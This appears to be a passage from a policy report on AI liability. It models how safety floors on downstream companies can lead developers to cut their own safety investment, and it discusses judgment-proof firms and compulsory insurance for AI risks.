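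Under American aviation law, claimants suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the probable cause of a crash, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Lawmakers could adopt the same compromise for AI audits, keeping the auditor's opinions out of injury cases while giving patients access to the scores, the methods and the records of what the model did.

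## How a safety duty on one company changes another company's effort

Companies decide how much to spend on safety long before a court decides how much each owes for an injury. Their decision depends on what they expect to pay if something goes wrong and what they expect the other companies in the supply chain to do.

Economists usually start from the principle that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this idea from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law and adds that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rule leaves with nothing to lose will invest too little in preventing it.

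### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Suppose Alder-1 sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. Alder could correct this with further training for $300,000, while Birch could add a program that checks units for $40,000. If Birch is the only company selling a medical version, it is the cheapest preventer. If twenty companies sell one, adding the program would cost them $800,000 in total, so Alder is the cheapest preventer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites several economic analyses that found developers tend to be the cheapest preventers. That makes sense for a flaw that every customer inherits, but a lawmaker can't know in advance how many customers a model will have.

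Birch is better placed to prevent harm from a bad adaptation, because it can compare the model before and after fine-tuning and knows what a good medical answer looks like. But Alder may be able to prevent some of these harms at the lowest cost. As *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes, companies often fine-tune on the developer's own servers. In that case, Alder could automatically check the model's refusals after every fine-tuning job at little cost.

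Liability for misuse is harder to assign because the person who misuses a model could prevent the harm simply by refraining, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) gives the example of a parking garage with an AI system that reads number plates. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the garage operator should bear the loss, since it can watch the entrance. For attacks such as feeding biased data to a chatbot, the paper proposes making the developer and the deployer jointly liable, because a fix may require both. If a company adapts an open model, the paper would hold that company liable first.

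Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, argues in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that lawmakers should ask what each company must contribute to make a product safe, rather than search for the single company best placed to prevent harm. He says they should also ask how a rule for one company changes what the others do. For example, if a law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own checks.

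### A model with two companies

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this worry mathematically. A developer first chooses how safe and how capable to make a general AI model. A downstream company then improves it for one field, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company or both. The version below leaves out capability to make the mechanism easier to follow.

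Alder raises safety from zero to b₀, and Birch raises it further to b₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r · b₁. Alder receives a share s of the revenue, and Birch receives the rest:

**Alder's profit = s · r · b₁ − c₀ · b₀²**

**Birch's profit = (1 − s) · r · b₁ − c₁ · (b₁ − b₀)²**

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because costs grow with the square of the effort, each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. Let r = 2, s = ½ and c₀ = c₁ = ½, in arbitrary units.

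Alder moves first and can predict Birch's response, so we solve for Birch's choice first. Birch's profit is b₁ − ½(b₁ − b₀)². Each additional unit of safety earns Birch 1, and its marginal cost equals the amount of safety Birch has already added. Birch therefore stops after adding 1 unit, which gives b₁ = b₀ + 1.

Alder knows this, so it expects a profit of b₀ + 1 − ½b₀², which is highest at b₀ = 1. Final safety is then 2, and each company earns 2 − ½ = 1.5.

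Now the regulator requires Birch, and only Birch, to sell a product with a safety of at least 1.6. The product already meets this standard, but the rule lets Alder invest nothing and rely on Birch to supply all the required safety. Alder's profit rises from 1.5 to 1.6, because it still gets half the revenue and has no costs. Birch earns 1.6 − ½(1.6)² = 0.32, which is poor but better than withdrawing the product. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

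Without the floor, this plan would have earned Alder 1 instead of 1.5, because Birch would have added its usual 1 and the product would have had a safety of 1.

The rule also wastes money. Before the rule, the two companies together spent 1 to reach a safety level of 2. Under the rule, Birch alone spends 1.28 to reach 1.6, because one company doing all the work has to take the most expensive steps.

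With the split held at half, a safety floor on Birch reduces final safety if it is between 1.5 and 2. If the floor is F, Alder earns F by investing nothing and 1.5 by carrying on as before, so the floor changes nothing until F is above 1.5, when Alder stops investing. Final safety is then F, which is below the original 2 until F reaches 2. Floors between 2 and 8 raise safety, but Birch has no profit left at 2, so above that Alder has to contribute something to keep Birch in business. Above 8, neither company would build the product.

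Adding a safety floor for Alder as well can remove the problem. Suppose Alder must reach at least 0.5. If it does only that, Birch still has to reach 1.6, and Alder earns 1.6 − ½(0.5)² = 1.475. This is less than the 1.5 Alder earns by investing 1, so it goes back to investing 1, well above its floor, and final safety returns to 2.

| | No rules | Floor of 1.6 on Birch | Floors of 0.5 on Alder and 1.6 on Birch | Floors of 2 on Alder and 4 on Birch |
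|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after Alder's work | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Final safety | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Combined spending | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 4 |
| Alder's profit | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Birch's profit | 1.5 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the last column, strict floors on both companies double the product's safety and raise both profits. The companies could not achieve this through promises alone. If Alder invested 2, Birch would earn more by adding 1 than the promised 2, leaving Alder with a profit of 1. Alder expects this, so it does not make the investment. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" in such cases, since each company can invest knowing that the other must too.

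### Where the model may fail

The result depends on Birch being able to do the safety work that Alder leaves out. Birch could plausibly do this for wrong drug doses, but not for help with biological weapons, which it isn't equipped to test for. If safety has several separate parts, a minimum standard for Birch on dosing errors gives Alder no reason to cut its work on weapons. The model also assumes that Birch can only increase safety, although fine-tuning often reduces it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later work.

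The model's result also requires customers to notice safety and pay for it. If they don't, neither company invests in safety without a rule, so there is no voluntary investment for a weak minimum standard to reduce. The model therefore fits faults that users notice better than it fits disasters that mainly hurt people who don't use the product.

Alder's choice also depends on whether it expects Birch to comply. Suppose Alder thinks Birch might ignore the floor and add only its usual 1. If Alder puts the probability of compliance at 80%, its best plan for exploiting the rule is to cut its own effort to 0.2. Its expected profit is then 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.02 = 1.5, the same as it earned before. Below 80%, Alder keeps investing, so better enforcement of a weak rule makes the harm more likely.

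The same arithmetic applies if Alder has many customers and the floor covers only some of them. If the customers are otherwise alike, Alder cuts its effort only when more than 80% of its business comes from companies the floor covers. A rule for hospitals alone would hardly affect a developer that sells to every industry, but it could matter a lot to one that sells mainly to medical companies.

Birch must also know how much Alder has invested. If Alder secretly invests nothing and Birch adds only 1, the product's safety is 1 and both companies lose money. Alder gains only if Birch discovers the shortfall and makes it up, so a developer in Alder's position would have a reason to tell customers plainly what it has stopped testing.

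The worked example fixes how the two companies split revenue, but real companies can renegotiate. Laufer and colleagues let the companies agree on a split after learning of the rule, and simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and splits under three theories of bargaining. Some rules still backfired under all three theories.

Bargaining reduces the problem in the worked example. Suppose the floor is 1.6 and the companies choose the split with the highest combined profit. Alder's share falls to just under 40%, so it no longer profits from exploiting the rule. It invests about 0.8, Birch adds about 1.2, and safety stays at 2. Alder would want compensation for accepting the smaller share, but Birch gains more than enough to pay it. With bargaining, the range of harmful floors shrinks from 1.5–2 to roughly 1.76–2.

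### A later model that finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied one developer that sells to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The study found that a minimum safety requirement on either the developer or its customers left total safety investment the same or raised it.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The costs probably matter most. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, Birch adds the same amount of safety whatever Alder does, so all of Alder's effort adds to the total. In Tsoy's model, each downstream company has a target for total safety and makes up whatever the developer leaves out. If the target is 2 and Alder's contribution falls from 1 to 0.5, Birch raises its own from 1 to 1.5 even without a law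 requiring it. A floor of 1.6 on total safety then changes nothing, because Birch already brings the total to 2.

The two models give different predictions about whether downstream companies do more safety work when the AI model they buy is less safe, which researchers could observe. Birch might well do more work on dosing errors, which its own customers complain about. It is less likely to do more work on a weakness it doesn't know exists.

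Tsoy finds that the developer may still do too little safety work. Alder's safety work benefits all its customers, but Alder negotiates a fee with each one separately and can't collect the full value of the improvement. The customers would be better off paying together for a safer model, but none has a reason to pay for the others. A subsidy for the developer's safety work could help. Tsoy's analysis is limited because it assumes perfect enforcement and similar customers, and it excludes catastrophic risks.

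Rules that are not about safety can also change how much downstream companies invest. In Qian and colleagues' model, policies that lower the prices of AI products can give companies less reason to improve them through fine-tuning, and these policies help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive.

### What evidence would settle the matter

Nobody has yet shown that an AI law backfired in this way, and Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law. A convincing study would need a rule that applies to downstream companies in one field but not to developers. Researchers could then compare developers that sell mostly into that field with developers that don't, before and after the rule.

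To show that a safety duty had backfired, researchers would have to test the original models and the finished products separately. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* gives outside safety audits as an example of what a developer might cut. But fewer audits would be evidence of backfiring only if the finished product also became less safe, since the downstream companies might have added better audits of their own.

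The EU will be a poor place to look for this side effect, even after its rules for high-risk systems come into force, because it already imposes duties on developers. American rules on particular uses of AI are a better place to look, although researchers would need spending records that companies rarely publish. Until such evidence exists, the model is a good reason to check any downstream rule for the side effect, but only weak evidence that a particular rule will have it.

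### When only the developer has a duty

Some people have the opposite worry, that rules for developers excuse careless users from responsibility. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a safety floor for the developer alone never lowers safety. With a floor of 1.5 for Alder, Birch still adds 1, and safety rises to 2.5. In Tsoy's model, Birch reduces its effort when Alder does more, but total safety doesn't fall.

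Both results concern a duty to invest in safety. A rule that makes the developer pay for every injury is different because it removes the user's own reason to be careful. Suppose Dunmore Hospital could prevent $400,000 of expected harm by spending $50,000 a year to train doctors to question the program's suggestions. Dunmore would pay for the training if it bore that loss, but it has no financial reason to do so if Alder bears all of it.

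Dunmore has a financial reason to do the training if it bears more than 12.5% of the loss, because its share would then cost more than the training. Splitting the loss works less well for expensive precautions. If the training cost $250,000 and Dunmore bore half the loss, it would save only $200,000 by training, so it would skip the training even though it was worth its cost overall.

A rule based on fault can avoid this. If a court makes Dunmore pay the full cost of harm that reasonable training would have prevented, Dunmore has a reason to spend up to $400,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to each one's part in the harm. Such a rule works only if the court can tell what each company did and could reasonably have done, which is expensive to prove when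 four companies hold the evidence.

Alder could also require training in its contracts, or charge careless customers more. But it can't see what happens on a hospital ward at night, so it would struggle to enforce the training requirement or work out how much extra to charge.

### Companies that cannot pay

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can lose. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. For such a company, the earlier formula for whether a test is worth its cost becomes:

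**Δ · min(A, H) > K**

As before, H is the harm and K is the cost. Δ is how much the precaution lowers the chance of harm, and A is what the company owns. The expression min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H.

Suppose Cedar Software has $1 million, and its program has a 2% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. A $50,000 test would halve that chance. The test would save society $200,000 a year on average, but it would save Cedar only $10,000, because Cedar can lose at most its $1 million. Liability alone therefore doesn't justify spending $50,000 on the test, though a well-run company might still buy it out of conscience or concern for its reputation.

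The company that can prevent harm at the lowest cost may be a bad choice to hold liable if it also has the least money. *LawAI Research Notes I* observes that deployers, and sometimes the laboratories that develop models, will have little money compared with the harm they could cause. Large companies can also create this problem on purpose by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

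Making Alder pay whatever Cedar can't would protect the victims better, but it would also give Alder a reason to refuse customers with little money, including start-ups with safe products.

Even Alder could not pay the damages from a large enough disaster. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where the damages would bankrupt any developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Alder, with $4 billion in revenue, would weigh a $500 billion disaster much as it weighs one just large enough to bankrupt it.

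A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. The model is the American state associations through which insurers cover the customers of a failed competitor. Each company would have a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but little power to inspect or correct their practices. A careful company could also pay for a reckless one, unless each company's contribution reflected its risk.

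### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could instead require companies to buy insurance before they sell, as most countries require of drivers. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $20 million would expect to pay $400,000 a year without the test and $200,000 with it. If its premium reflected the difference, Cedar would save $200,000 in premiums by spending $50,000 on the test. Victims could also collect from the insurer.

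Cedar might not survive a $200,000 premium. If its customers won't pay enough to cover an accurate premium, the program's expected harm exceeds its value to them, and society loses little when Cedar withdraws it. But because insurers have little data on past AI losses, they may set the premium too high and drive a useful product off the market.

If an insurer can't tell whether Cedar ran the test, it will charge the same either way. Cedar then has even less reason to run it, because the insurer now pays for the harm. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, but a company with $1 million can't pay much. Compulsory insurance therefore works best alongside tests that an insurer can check.

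CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how, when insurance works well, companies adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and those practices become cheaper and better understood as they spread. The obstacle, according to the title, is that insurers are retreating from AI. EconoFact is less pessimistic. It reports that many existing policies already cover some AI risks and that some insurers are developing new policies, while others exclude certain AI incidents. Exclusions can be hard to apply, since it may be impossible to prove whether AI was used in a cyberattack.

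Insurers might also pay for research that no single developer would fund. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that a company bears the full cost of its safety research while its competitors get much of the benefit. An insurer that covers fifty AI companies would save money on all of them from the same research. American car insurers fund crash tests for much the same reason. An insurer with only a few AI customers would have little incentive to fund such research, so the benefit depends on an AI insurance market that barely exists.

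Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, support compulsory insurance only where an activity could cause serious damage and bankrupt the company responsible. By that standard, a hospital program that suggests drug doses is a reasonable candidate, but a program that drafts marketing emails is not. They also warn that insurance should not be the only form of financial security. A deposit or a guarantee from a parent company could serve the same purpose when insurers won't offer cover.

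Nuclear power shows how a country can insure very large losses. American operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Even that would not cover every conceivable accident. AI also has fewer companies to share the cost and no comparable number of licensed sites.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against losses that no private insurer could cover, and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the risks in a survey scored with the "Bayesian truth serum", a method that rewards honesty by favouring answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

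The fee would give Alder a reason to reduce the risk of a disaster it could never pay for, but the fee would be only as accurate as the estimated probability of that disaster. For a $100 billion disaster, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 implies a fee of $10 million, and 1 in 1 million implies $100,000. A scoring method can encourage experts to give their honest opinion, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has. If their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the government would do better to require the tests directly than to rely on the fee.
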